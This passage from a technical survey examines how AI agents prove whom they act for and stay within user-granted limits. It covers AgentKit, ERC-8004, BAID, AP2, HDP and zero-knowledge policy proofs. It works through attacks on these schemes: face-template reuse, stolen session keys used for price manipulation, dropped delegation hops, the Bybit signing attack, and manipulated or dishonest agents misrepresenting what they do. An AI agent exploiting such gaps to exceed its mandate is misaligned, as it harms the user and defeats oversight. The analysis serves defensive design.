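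The limit depends on the server's settings and code. AgentKit has a "free" mode, in which human-backed agents never pay. A service that uses this mode without its own limit could serve many bots sharing one registered key. AgentLair's code has a smaller flaw. It reads a person's count, sends the email and only then raises the count, so several simultaneous requests may each be accepted as the first.

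### Public links and withdrawal

For a per-person limit to work, AgentBook has to return the same identifier for all of Alice's wallets. In Pico's code, the lookup takes only a wallet address and a blockchain as inputs, not the service making the request, so two services that look up the same wallet should get the same identifier. Since the registry is on a public blockchain, anyone can presumably look up many wallets and group those that belong to one person.

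This gives up some of the privacy of World ID, which uses a different nullifier for each application. U.Today reports that x402 payments already leave public trails that may expose behavior. With AgentBook, an observer could combine the trails of all of Alice's agents. If she ordered a hat through one of them, the store would also have her delivery address.

It is unclear how Alice can withdraw a registration. Her grant ends after seven days, but none of the published instructions give an end date for the AgentBook entry. Browserbase warns that ending a session does not unregister the wallet, but doesn't explain what would. SkillsMP gives a command for registering a wallet but none for removing it. Hex's *agent_world*, a programming library for AgentBook, lists functions for checking signatures, looking up wallets and registering them, but none for removing them. AI CERTs also calls the procedure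 unclear.

The full version of AgentKit is meant to build on World ID 4.0, but replacing a World ID key would not by itself remove the old agent key from AgentBook. If an agent's wallet were stolen, Alice would have to ask each service to block its address. A service that blocked her identifier instead would shut out all her agents.

### Agents without a known human

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, starts from the agent rather than the person and has three registries. The identity registry lists each agent as a token held in its owner's wallet. The reputation registry collects feedback from clients. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that agents can submit verifiable proofs of their work to the validation registry. Pico put the number of registered agents at more than 49,400 in March 2026.

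Base explains that an agent signs in to a service by signing a one-time number, and the service checks that the agent's wallet owns the identity token. This resembles AgentKit's check, but it returns an agent's number instead of a person's identifier. One person can register a thousand agents without anyone noticing, and a token's owner can sell it, presumably along with its reputation.

Unlike AgentBook, ERC-8004 gives an agent a history. So far this history can be thin. Base lists contracts for identity and reputation but none for validation. QuickNode's *Agent #2130* (2026) shows an agent with 15 pieces of feedback, all from a single client. QuickNode excluded all 15 from the agent's score and lists validations as "Coming Soon". A service could use AgentBook to count only one ERC-8004 review per person, which would make a reputation harder to fake.

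### Binding person, agent and code

Lin and colleagues object that ERC-8004 doesn't tie an agent to a person who is liable for it. They also object that a key shows neither who operates an agent nor which code it runs. Their proposal, Binding Agent ID (BAID), builds the agent's identifier from a commitment to its program, a hash of its security configuration, the user's identifier and a name. The configuration includes a template of the user's face.

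The user passes an identity check, proves the result in zero knowledge, then registers the agent with a contract. BAID also includes a withdrawal function, which is absent from AgentBook's published instructions. It marks the agent as deregistered but keeps its record for audits. In the paper's tests, registering an agent used 507,763 gas and deregistering it used 124,117. At CoinLab's November prices, registration would cost about 5 cents and deregistration about 1 cent.

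When the agent acts, it uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The proof has three parts:

1. A camera photographs the user, and a neural network turns the picture into a list of 128 numbers, v. The program compares v with the stored template t and proves that their similarity, (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖), is at least a threshold τ.
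2. The program proves that the hash of its configuration matches the registered one.
3. For each turn of its work, it proves that the committed program processed the inputs correctly and that the proof of the previous turn was valid.

The agent presents a credential, signed with the user's key, that lists what the agent may do. The proof also requires the agent's program to match a commitment, which improves on AgentKit. A thief who copies the agent key but runs a different program can't produce a valid proof.

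The face check is much weaker. Both v and t are part of the witness, so the verifier sees neither, and the proof shows only that the prover had two similar lists of numbers. Someone who has the template can use it as both v and t, which gives a perfect similarity of 1 without any camera. Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the machine that runs the agent and stores the template. Their relation requires no liveness check or signature from the camera, so this attacker could pass the face check and run the genuine program under Alice's identity with their own instructions.

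BAID is also slow to generate proofs. On a laptop with an Apple M1 chip, the face check took 15 seconds to prove, the configuration 31 seconds and each turn about 40 seconds. Alice's agent would therefore need almost a minute and a half to prove its first turn, although a verifier could check the proof in 43 milliseconds.

Lin and colleagues state that the size of the final proof does not depend on the number of turns, but in their own measurements it grew from 737 kilobytes after the first turn to 987 after the second and 1,236 after the third. At this rate, an agent that took 100 turns a day would have a proof of about 175 megabytes after seven days. The agent could start a new chain of proofs each day, but Alice would then have to show her face daily. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), which uses BAID in a larger design, describes proving every step of a language model's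 reasoning as too computationally demanding for routine operation and uses three levels of verification instead.

| | AgentKit | ERC-8004 | Binding Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a request shows | Someone holds a key that an Orb-verified person registered | Someone controls the wallet that owns an agent's entry | The committed program ran, and the prover had two matching face templates |
| What it adds | Limits per person | A public history of the agent | Protection against changed code |
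| What it assumes | World enrolls people correctly, and they keep their agent keys | Clients give honest feedback, and the owner keeps the token | The identity check is reliable, and the agent's machine supplies real face data |

### World's case and its critics

An AgentBook entry doesn't include the name of the person behind the agent or the scope of what the agent may do. A power of attorney includes the name of the person who grants it and usually what the other person may do, so it is generous to compare AgentKit to giving an agent "power of attorney", as Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity did, according to BusinessGhana's *World launches tool to verify humans behind AI shopping agents*.

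The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) uses the same comparison for KYA-OS, and it fits that protocol better because the agent has to prove its own identity, its user's identity and that the user delegated the task at hand to it. BusinessGhana also reports that AgentKit signals to websites that a verified human approves of the agent's purchasing decisions, but Alice registered her agent before it had made any purchasing decisions.

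An extension for the agent program OpenClaw comes closer to such approval. According to ClawHub, it can pause chosen tools until the user provides a World-backed proof. Alice would lose much of the benefit of having an agent if she had to approve every swap, so the extension also lets one approval cover a whole session or agent. Within that scope, the proof again doesn't show that she approved a particular swap.

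World's better argument is that some services need to count each person only once. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a World engineer argues that payments create friction but can't enforce a limit per person, and that ticket sales need both. World's launch post, quoted in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, gives the example of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents where a few people used large numbers of agents to promote certain tokens and distort engagement figures. AgentKit could have made this much harder, even if some of the keys had been transferred to other people.

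Critics point to a conflict of interest. EMARKETER's *Biometric agent verification solution raises trust questions over OpenAI link* notes that Altman also runs OpenAI, whose agents create the activity that World offers to police. Who controls the system matters if many websites come to depend on it, even though the conflict doesn't make World's proofs less valid. AI CERTs says World controls the AgentBook registry, so a change of policy could affect every service that uses it.

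Websites may get alternatives to AgentKit. Cloudflare, which helped develop x402, announced its own identity tool in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the tool lets merchants confirm that an agent is acting for a customer and comes with a wallet for the agent. World has meanwhile begun to offer agent verification to banks, Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. The need for an Orb scan still limits AgentKit's reach. World's engineer says that future versions will also accept passports, but a person with two passports might then get two quotas.

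World also wants AgentKit to make agents accountable, according to Unchained. The Paypers notes that websites can block users who act in bad faith. But a merchant who has lost money to an agent may want to sue its owner, and an anonymous identifier is little help in court.

China's system can identify the person behind an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* explains that the public security ministry checks a person's identity and passes on only a reference number. A second state body, SIC, links this number to the person's agent keys without learning who the person is. The two bodies can trace an agent to a named person only by combining their records. Merchants would know that the authorities can find the person responsible, but Alice would have to trust two parts of the same state not to do so without good reason.

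## Stating and limiting what the agent may do

Registering an agent's key doesn't limit what the agent may do. To check the third claim, that the swap is within what Alice granted, a program needs her grant in a form it can compare with a request. She can provide this in a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do, within what limits, and until when.

### Alice's mandate, field by field

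Suppose Alice keeps her USDC in a smart-contract wallet, an Ethereum account whose program decides which transactions it makes. She signs the mandate with her main key, which controls the wallet, and the wallet stores the terms.

| Field | Alice's value | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet and chain | Her wallet, on Ethereum | Someone could reuse the mandate at a wallet with the same address on another chain |
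| Agent key | The address of the agent's key | Anyone could send requests |
| Exchange and function | One contract, and only its swap function | The agent could transfer USDC to anybody |
| Tokens | Sell USDC, buy ether | An attacker could invent a worthless token and sell it to her |
| Recipient | Her own wallet | The exchange would pay whomever the request names |
| Daily cap | 200,000,000 (200 USDC with six decimals) | A single request could empty the wallet |
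| Start and expiry | t₀ and t₀ + 604,800 seconds | A key copied from an old server would still work years later |
| Nonce (one-time number) | 17, the wallet's current mandate number | Alice could not cancel the mandate by moving the wallet on to number 18 |

Alice described her grant as 200 USDC a day on one exchange for seven days. Her description leaves out the token to buy and the recipient. A thief with the agent's key could exploit either omission to take her money while staying under the daily cap.

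### How the wallet enforces it

The agent key is now a session key, which the wallet accepts only for certain actions and for a limited time. On the third day the agent signs a request to swap 150 USDC for ether. The wallet's program then does the following:

1. It recovers the signer's address from the signature and compares it with the agent key.
2. It compares the exchange, function, tokens and recipient with the mandate.
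3. It checks that the mandate number is current, that the request's own one-time number is new, and that the block time t lies between start and expiry.
4. It computes the day number d = ⌊(t − t₀) / 86,400⌋. If a new day has begun, it resets the day's total S to zero.
5. It checks that S + 150,000,000 ≤ 200,000,000.
6. It stores the new total, lets the exchange take exactly 150 USDC, and calls the swap function.

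If any check fails, the whole transaction fails and no USDC moves. The exchange does not need to read the mandate because it receives only a call from Alice's wallet.

Unless Alice wants to keep her limits secret, none of this needs a zero-knowledge proof, because the wallet has the cap, the total and the amount, and can compare them itself.

How the wallet defines a day affects how much the agent can swap. If the wallet used calendar days and the mandate started at noon, the seven days would span eight dates and the agent could swap 1,600 USDC instead of 1,400. Counting days from t₀ avoids this, but the agent can still swap 200 USDC just before a day ends and another 200 just after. A rolling 24-hour window would prevent that, but the wallet would have to store individual swaps.

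A thief who steals the agent key can't send the ether elsewhere, but can still make Alice trade at a terrible price. Swap functions usually accept a minimum amount of ether to receive. The thief can set this minimum to zero, buy ether on the exchange to push up its price just before Alice's swap, and sell it afterwards. In the worst case, Alice loses nearly all of the 200 USDC each day. A price limit in the mandate would help, but it would have to follow the market, so the wallet would need a source of current prices.

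### Mandates for merchants and card payments

A wallet can limit only the money it holds. If Alice's agent pays by card, the merchant and the payment companies have to check her mandate themselves. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives them a common format for mandates. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announces the protocol's transfer to an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the association's announcement to 28 April 2026. Google still has influence because its staff help chair one of the two working groups continuing the work, according to the FIDO Alliance. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the other.

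The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate: a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the payment side that the agent may pay for it. Older descriptions use the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate. Each type can be open, stating conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving a specific one.

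Suppose Alice wants a news subscription as soon as it costs less than $100, and doesn't want to wait at the screen:

1. Her agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, which contain her conditions, an expiry time and the agent's public key.
2. A program called the Trusted Surface, which must not use a language model, displays the conditions, asks for her consent (with a fingerprint, for example) and signs both mandates.
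3. When the price falls, the merchant signs an offer. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of this offer.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, compares the closed Payment Mandate with Alice's conditions and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the closed Checkout Mandate with her conditions and its own offer, then starts the payment.

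AP2 allows the Trusted Surface to sign the mandate with either Alice's key or a key belonging to the company that provides the agent. If it uses the company's key, the mandate is the company's attestation that Alice agreed and does not contain her signature.

AP2's conditions don't quite fit Alice's trading grant. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a Payment Mandate can limit the size of each payment, the total budget and how often payments are made. If Alice allows one payment a day of up to $200, the agent can't split the day's trading into swaps of $150 and $50. If she allows payments on demand with a total budget of $1,400, the agent can spend it all on the first day. She would need seven mandates, each with a $200 budget and a one-day window, or a new type of condition, which AP2 lets developers define.

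The documentation also makes it easy to set the budget too high. The limit for a single payment is in cents, so 20000 means $200, but the sample budget of 1000.00 seems to be in dollars. A programmer who copies 20000 from the payment limit to the budget would let the agent spend $20,000.

To enforce a budget, somebody has to add up past payments. Alice's wallet keeps one total for everything it spends, whereas AP2 only requires that the verifier track earlier payments. The credential provider can do this if the agent always uses the same provider. AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the agent has to enforce this rule on itself, and AP2 treats an agent run by a language model as a potential attacker, so the rule does little to protect Alice.

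AP2 mandates use a format called SD-JWT, which lets salted hashes replace parts of a signed document. The agent reveals only what each verifier needs, so the news service can confirm that it is on Alice's list of merchants without seeing the others. The hash of the merchant's offer also needs protection, since anyone can guess a standard product at its list price and check the guess against the hash. AP2 relies on randomness in the merchant's signature to prevent this, so it rules out Ed25519, which always gives the same signature for the same message. It suggests ECDSA instead, but many software libraries make ECDSA deterministic too, so choosing ECDSA may not be enough.

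Mastercard contributed a similar design to the FIDO Alliance. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* announced that the company was publishing the specification and a first implementation as open source. The project's summary, agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, explains that the credential provider signs a credential naming Alice's key, and Alice then signs one naming the agent's key and her conditions. Verifiers enforce the amount, payee and merchant, but the product's name, brand, color and size are only context. An agent could therefore buy shoes in the wrong size without violating the enforceable part of its mandate.

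### From Alice to an orchestrator to a sub-agent

AP2 leaves delegation from one agent to another out of scope, but agents often divide their work. Suppose Alice's agent is an orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks to other agents, and it gives some of the trades to a sub-agent.

| | Alice | Orchestrator | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per day | Everything in the wallet | 200 USDC | 50 USDC |
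| Place | Anywhere | One exchange | The same exchange |
| Period | No end | Seven days | The third day |

Each scope must lie within the one before it in every field, so S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀, where S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the sets of actions that Alice, the orchestrator and the sub-agent may take. A grant of 50 USDC a day for ten days totals 500 USDC, far below Alice's 1,400, but it breaks this rule because it outlasts her seven days. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used sign-in standard, requires such narrowing at each step. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, adds that a delegate may pass on all the authority it holds, but never more.

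To make the rule enforceable, Alice signs the orchestrator's key and S₁. The orchestrator signs the sub-agent's key, S₂, and a hash of Alice's mandate. The sub-agent signs the request. A verifier that receives all of this can check the three signatures, then either compare the scopes field by field or test the request against both S₁ and S₂. If the orchestrator set a cap of 500 USDC in the sub-agent's grant, a request for 300 would still fail because it exceeds Alice's cap of 200.

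As well as checking each chain, the verifier has to count all the sub-agents' swaps toward Alice's daily total. If the orchestrator gives five sub-agents 50 USDC a day each, each grant is within Alice's, but together they allow 250. Her wallet can easily keep track of the total, but five separate services can't do so unless they share it.

*AI Identity* (2026) finds no widely deployed token format with an explicit, cryptographically verifiable delegation chain. Bucci and colleagues name two existing formats, UCAN and ZCAPs, as leading candidates because holders can narrow the permissions they pass on but not widen them. In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, Saavedra Martinez (2026) proposes a check that takes the credentials, the proof of control over them, the chain of grants, the verifier's policy and the current revocation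 status, and returns true or false. He treats a blockchain as an optional way to protect the record.

### What Human Delegation Provenance checks

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) also records a chain, but for a different purpose. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, wants anyone to be able to trace an action back to a human authorization without a network connection. For Alice, an issuer would create a token that identifies her and contains her instruction in plain language, a session identifier and an expiry time. The issuer signs all of this, which gives the root signature σ₀. Each agent that handles the task adds an entry called a hop, with a sequence number, the agent's identifier, the time and a summary of the action. The signature on hop n covers

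[σ₀, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁, hₙ]

where the earlier hops include their signatures and hₙ does not yet have one. If someone later changes the orchestrator's hop, its signature and the sub-agent's both become invalid.

A verifier checks the version, expiry time, root signature, hop numbering, hop signatures, number of hops and session identifier. A token can pass all seven checks even if Alice's instruction reads "swap up to 200 USDC a day" and the sub-agent's hop reads "swap 500 USDC". None of the checks compares a hop with the instruction, and a hop has no field for a scope, so the verifier can't determine how much authority the orchestrator meant to pass on. HDP therefore doesn't enforce the narrowing rule. Dalugoda acknowledges this and leaves enforcement to the application.

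The signatures are also weaker evidence than they appear. In version 0.1 the issuer's key signs every hop, so, as Dalugoda acknowledges, a hop signature shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the agent produced it. The same key signs the root, so if the agents hold it in order to add hops themselves, any of them could forge a new authorization from Alice. A central signing service would avoid this, but the agents would then need a connection to add a hop.

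Verification fails if someone removes a hop from the middle of the chain, but not if they remove the last hop, contrary to Dalugoda's claim that removing any hop makes it fail. No signature fixes the chain's final length, so the sub-agent can delete its own hop and forward a token that passes all seven checks but whose record ends at the orchestrator. The recipient would notice only if it knew from another source who had sent the token.

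### Delegation through a sign-in provider

Many online services already handle a simpler form of delegation through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind requests like "allow this app to read your calendar". *AI Identity* argues that with unmodified OAuth, an agent must either impersonate the user by reusing the user's token or rely on a broad API key. In a newer method, the authorization server issues a token that names the user and the agent separately.

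South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, build a fuller scheme on OAuth and OpenID Connect, which adds sign-in to it. Alice signs in with an OpenID Provider (Google, for example), registers her agent there and issues a delegation token. As *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), another paper on the scheme, explains, a service checks three tokens:

- The user's ID token, signed by the provider, identifies Alice.
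- The agent-ID token describes the agent, including its capabilities and limitations if she wishes.
- The delegation token, signed by Alice, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do.

A service that trusts the provider can thus verify who delegated what to which agent. However, ordinary OpenID Connect users don't have their own signing keys. Alice would need one, or somebody would have to sign for her, which would again replace her signature with an attestation.

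South and colleagues want the limits to be structured permissions for particular resources, because natural-language instructions are too ambiguous and an attacker can manipulate a model into ignoring them. A language model may still help write the permissions. If Alice types "trade on my exchange, but never more than 200 a day", the model turns this into rules, which she corrects and approves. The service then enforces the rules, so the agent can't exceed them even if it is manipulated. But if the model drops "a day" and Alice doesn't notice, the service will enforce the wrong limit.

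They concede that their scheme could entrench large identity providers, concentrate private data with them and require repeated sign-ins, but reply that "perfect should not be the enemy of good". Merchants and users also have a legal reason to want explicit limits. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, Alice may be liable for something she never permitted if the other party could reasonably believe that her agent had permission. A merchant who can read the agent's limits would find it harder to claim that a purchase beyond them looked authorized.

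### Why forbidding redelegation can backfire

Alice might not want her agent to delegate its permissions. HDP lets her limit the number of hops, and OIDC-A also allows a maximum chain length. Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such bans usually make a system less secure. In his example, someone who may query and update a database has already reached the maximum delegation depth and wants to run a query with a program they only partly trust. Since they can't give the program permission only to query, they may share their own credential, which also lets it change the data.

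The same could happen with Alice's orchestrator. If it can't give the sub-agent a spending limit of 50 USDC a day, it may share its own key, which has a limit of 200. The wallet then can't distinguish the two agents, so Alice doesn't know which of them made a bad trade. A key that can't be copied doesn't solve this, because the orchestrator can still sign whatever the sub-agent asks for.

Karp suggests replacing a ban with a request, such as "Please do not delegate", and asking delegates who ignore it to give a reason. The logs then show Alice where her policy gets in the way. His argument is convincing where the alternative is a shared key, but weaker where Alice is concerned with who receives the authority rather than how much they receive. For example, the law may require a company to keep certain data from outside contractors, and a request not to delegate wouldn't satisfy a regulator.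 Even then, the company has to enforce the ban through contracts and audits, because the signature on a request can't show who prepared it.

### Expiry and revocation

Suppose Alice learns on the fourth day that someone has copied the agent key. She sends a transaction that raises the wallet's mandate number to 18, which invalidates mandate 17. The change takes effect when a block includes her transaction, usually within seconds. A thief who sees the pending transaction can offer a higher fee and get one more swap in first. Bucci and colleagues call this race between revocation and action unavoidable. The daily cap limits the thief to what remains of that day's 200 USDC.

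Away from the blockchain, how quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how often services check for it. HDP has no revocation, because a verifier that works offline can't check whether Alice has withdrawn her authorization. A stolen token works within its session until it expires, after 24 hours by default. Dalugoda contrasts this with the Intent Provenance Protocol, in which agents must consult a central registry before every action. That makes revocation faster, but agents can't act when the registry is down, and whoever runs it can see when they act.

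AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in its documentation last one hour. An hour suits a purchase that Alice expects today, but not one that waits for a price to fall. For the second kind, she would have to approve new mandates repeatedly or sign one that lasts for weeks.

Revocation also has to reach the whole chain. If Alice cancels the orchestrator's mandate, a service that checks only the sub-agent's grant will keep accepting its requests. If the service can't reach the revocation list, it has to risk either refusing valid requests or accepting revoked ones. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, want it to refuse by default, including during a network outage, with exceptions for cases like emergency access, where a refusal could do more harm. Refusing seems right for a swap of 150 USDC,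 as Alice can usually wait.

### Whether Alice can still change her mind

A mandate can still be current and unrevoked after Alice has stopped needing it. Perhaps she wanted ether for a payment on Thursday, and by Friday she has made it. Bucci and colleagues call an agent's continued activity after that point "ghost execution". The wallet's checks still pass because the key is valid, the period is open and the amount is below the cap, and the mandate doesn't record what the ether was for.

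Bucci and colleagues also ask whether the person can still direct or withdraw the grant when the agent acts, a question none of the formats above address. If Alice is unconscious in a hospital on the third day, her agent keeps trading. Her World ID remains valid, and Zagarella's attestation shows only that she was present when she signed. Bucci and colleagues call the missing information "subject agency state" and distinguish five conditions: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. The grant would stay in force if Alice were temporarily unavailable, but if she were unresponsive, authority would pass to a person she had named in advance.

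A smart contract could approximate this with a check-in. Alice's wallet might refuse all swaps unless her main key has signed a message in the past 48 hours. But this rule would stop the agent while she is hiking without a phone signal, when she may need it most. Anyone with her key could also check in for her.

Bucci and colleagues would instead infer her condition from her responsiveness and usual behavior. This could detect more, but it would require continuously monitoring the person the system is meant to protect. They leave open who would have the authority to decide that she is impaired. A wrong decision could be serious, because the system would then stop treating her new instructions as authoritative. At a minimum, it should still accept instructions that only reduce the agent's authority. Otherwise a false alarm could prevent Alice from stopping an agent that is losing her money.

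### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

Even when signers are present, well and paying attention, their signatures don't prove that they understood what they signed. On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The money was in a smart-contract wallet that required several people to sign each transaction, and the required signers signed the one that made the theft possible.

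Investigators hired by Bybit traced the attack to Safe, the provider of the wallet software. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and planted code in the web page that Bybit's staff used to prepare transactions. The page displayed a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets but sent the signers' hardware devices an instruction to run the attackers' code with the wallet's own permissions. The devices didn't show this instruction in a form that people could readily understand, and the signers approved it. The wallet's contract correctly found enough valid signatures and carried out the instruction, which replaced the wallet's program with one that let the attackers withdraw everything.

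The contract checked the signatures against the bytes it received but could not check whether those bytes matched what was shown on screen, so nobody had to forge a signature or steal a signing key.

AP2's Trusted Surface has the same weak point. AP2 bans language models from it, but ordinary code can also be compromised, as Safe's web page was. AP2 states that, after a successful check, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user saw, but they are evidence only of what the Trusted Surface signed. If a compromised app shows Alice a cap of 200 USDC and asks her key to sign 200,000, her wallet will enforce the cap of 200,000.

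Narrow mandates would have helped Bybit. If the staff had made routine transfers with a session key that could only send ether to the intended wallet, the contract would have blocked the replacement of its program, whatever the signers believed they were approving. A delay before any change to the program would also have given somebody time to cancel it. The main keys would still have to sign each new mandate, but rarely enough that the signers could read every field on a second, independent device.

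## Proving that a particular request satisfies a policy

Alice's wallet can check the swap against her limits because it has both the limits and the request. This doesn't work if the rules or the facts they apply to must stay secret, or if the evaluation takes too much computation for a contract. In these cases, somebody off-chain can evaluate the request and give the wallet a proof of the result.

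Suppose the company that runs Alice's agent screens each trade for signs of fraud. If the wallet stored the screening rules, anyone could read them, including fraudsters. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard for such cases, compares this to a corporate expense card, whose fraud rules neither the cardholder nor the merchant sees.

Sometimes the facts are secret rather than the rules. *Authorization Without Disclosure* (Hasbini, 2026) describes an auditor who must confirm that a bank's agents stayed within their authority, although the bank is not allowed to disclose its customers' business. The paper proposes proving that an action was within the user's grant without revealing the grant or the instructions. It uses STARKs, proofs that need no secret setup but are 50 to 150 kilobytes long. At 16 gas per byte, a 100-kilobyte proof would use at least 1.6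 million gas on Ethereum for its call data alone, so the design is better suited to off-chain checks.

The remaining reason to use a proof is cost. A contract's first read of each stored value in a transaction costs 2,100 gas, so directly evaluating a rule that needs about 100 of Alice's past trades costs as much as checking a Groth16 proof. The proof is cheaper for a longer history, but it must also show that the history is the one on the chain.

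### The authorization relation

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández define what such a proof should establish. The verifier sees six public values:

| Public value | Meaning | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| id | Commitment to the agent's secret key | Her trading agent |
| h_q | Commitment to the request | Swap 150 USDC for ether on this exchange |
| h_c | Commitment to the context | For example, how much the agent has already swapped today |
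| pid | Hash of the policy's code and version | The screening rules now in force |
| n | One-time number | The number of this request |
| t | Time | The third day |

The witness consists of the agent's secret key sk, the random number ρ used to commit to it, private attributes a, the full request q and the full context c. Four conditions must hold, and leaving out any of them permits a different attack:

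1. Com(sk; ρ) = id. The prover knows the agent's key. Without this condition, a stranger's agent could make a proof that names Alice's agent.
2. H(q) = h_q. The request that the policy evaluates is the one behind the public commitment. Without it, the agent could have the policy evaluate a swap of 1 USDC and attach the result to a swap of 150,000.
3. H(c) = h_c. The same holds for the context. Without it, the agent could tell the policy that it has swapped nothing today, while the public commitment contains the true total.
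4. P(a, q, c) = 1, where P is the policy that pid identifies. Without it, the proof would show that the agent knows its key and its request, but not that anybody permits the request.

Requests also need an unambiguous encoding. If a program joined the digits of two fields, an amount of 15 with a fee of 0 and an amount of 1 with a fee of 50 would both become "150" and have the same hash.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández call the four conditions the minimum for verifying a specific request, but the conditions don't seem sufficient, because none of them ties the attributes a to the agent. If the policy admits only agents with a high security clearance, the prover can enter "high". The policy could require an issuer's signature on the attributes, but one agent could then use another's signed attributes, because P doesn't receive the agent's identifier. A fifth condition would have to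 tie the attributes to that identifier.

The context has a similar problem. The third condition guarantees that the policy used the context behind h_c, but not that this context is true. If the agent chooses h_c itself, it can commit to a false total and use the same false total in the policy. *ERC-8366* (junbeomlee, August 2026), another Ethereum proposal, prevents this by requiring the contract to build the list of public inputs itself, taking each one from the payment, the state of the chain or values that the owner registered. Anything else the prover supplies must be part of the witness, and the circuit must authenticate it, for instance by checking a merchant's signature on a price.

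ERC-8366 is also closer to Alice's case when she wants to hide a limit. She would register a commitment to the limit, and her agent would prove that a payment satisfies it, without anyone having to trust the agent. But each registered policy permits only one payment, so even one payment a day would take seven registrations a week.

### Freshness

A valid proof remains valid, so an attacker who records one could present it again. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández leave this problem to the gateway, the program that checks requests. It accepts a request only if the proof is valid, the number n has not been used before, and the time t lies within the permitted period. Both n and t must be public inputs of the proof, because otherwise the attacker could attach a new number to an old proof.

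They add that compromising the gateway would remove only this protection against replay, because the other guarantees depend on the proof. That is true for an auditor who checks the proofs later, but the guarantees help less when the request arrives, because a compromised gateway can let it through without any proof.

### What the prototype does

The prototype's Groth16 circuit consists of 531 equations, called constraints. The gateway is an ordinary web service rather than a smart contract. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández ran it 20 times on a desktop computer and report these averages:

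| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Computing the witness | 62 ms |
| Generating the proof | 352 ms |
| Verifying the proof | 309 ms |
| Proof size | 805 bytes |

An agent could therefore prove a request in about 0.4 seconds, which is fast enough for Alice's trades. The verification time is a poor measure of the check itself because each measurement includes starting the program. The 805 bytes are presumably a text version of the three curve points, which take up 256 bytes on Ethereum.

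The prototype ties a proof to the agent's key, a one-time number, a time and the hash of a plan. It also checks private attributes against a policy built into the circuit. Its public inputs include no context commitment or policy identifier, and it commits to a whole plan rather than to the tool, resource and arguments of one request. Nobody outside the project has audited the circuit.

The plan may be less firmly tied to the proof than Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández claim. They list SHA256(plan) = h_plan as one of the relation's constraints. But SHA-256 works on individual bits, and expressing bit operations as equations over large numbers takes many constraints. A single run normally needs more than 20,000, so a circuit with 531 can't contain one. The software probably computes the hash outside the circuit and passes it in as a public input. Nobody could then attach the finished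 proof to another hash, but a dishonest agent could still do what the second condition is supposed to prevent: check a harmless plan against the policy and publish the hash of a different one.

The paper acknowledges that its security arguments are informal. It doesn't explicitly construct the algorithm that would extract a witness from a successful attacker. It also gives the wrong reason for a correct result, that a proof for one agent isn't valid for another. It says that such a proof would contradict soundness, but soundness rules out proofs of false statements, and the statement about the second agent may be true. The proof fails for the second agent because changing id changes L in Groth16's equation while A, B and C stay the same, so the two sides no longer match. This covers an attacker who reuses a proof unchanged. A complete argument would also have to cover an attacker who turns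 a valid proof into a different one.

### Alice's swap under ERC-8354

ERC-8354 puts a similar check on the blockchain. The company that screens Alice's trades registers a policy domain, an entry that records which program evaluates its rules and which contract verifies the proofs. It also publishes a hash of its ruleset in an on-chain registry. A Merkle root, called the policy root, summarizes the registry's contents. If the rules are easy to guess, the company must add random data before hashing them.

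Alice's wallet still enforces her mandate by direct comparison, but now it also requires the company's verdict:

1. The agent proposes to swap 150 USDC. It sends the proposal to the company's policy engine, because it doesn't know the rules itself.
2. The engine computes the action commitment, a hash of the chain, the policy domain, the agent's number, the exchange's address, the amount of ether sent (zero here), the hash of the call data and a sequence number. The call data contain the 150 USDC, the recipient and the minimum amount of ether to receive.
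3. The engine runs a fixed interpreter, a program that reads the ruleset as data and applies it to the action. It proves that the ruleset is the registered one, that the action matches the commitment and that the result is "allow".
4. The same program derives a nullifier from the domain, the agent, the action commitment and the sequence number. If the engine could choose the nullifier freely, it could issue several usable verdicts for one action.
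5. The engine sends the agent the proof and a verdict, which contains the policy root, the action commitment, the nullifier, an expiry time and the address that may use the verdict. Without this address, someone who saw the verdict in a pending transaction could use it first.
6. The wallet, acting as the guard contract, recomputes the action commitment from the call it is about to make and compares it with the verdict. A shared contract then confirms that the verdict is current and unused, that the policy root is acceptable and that the proof is valid. It records the nullifier, and the wallet calls the exchange.

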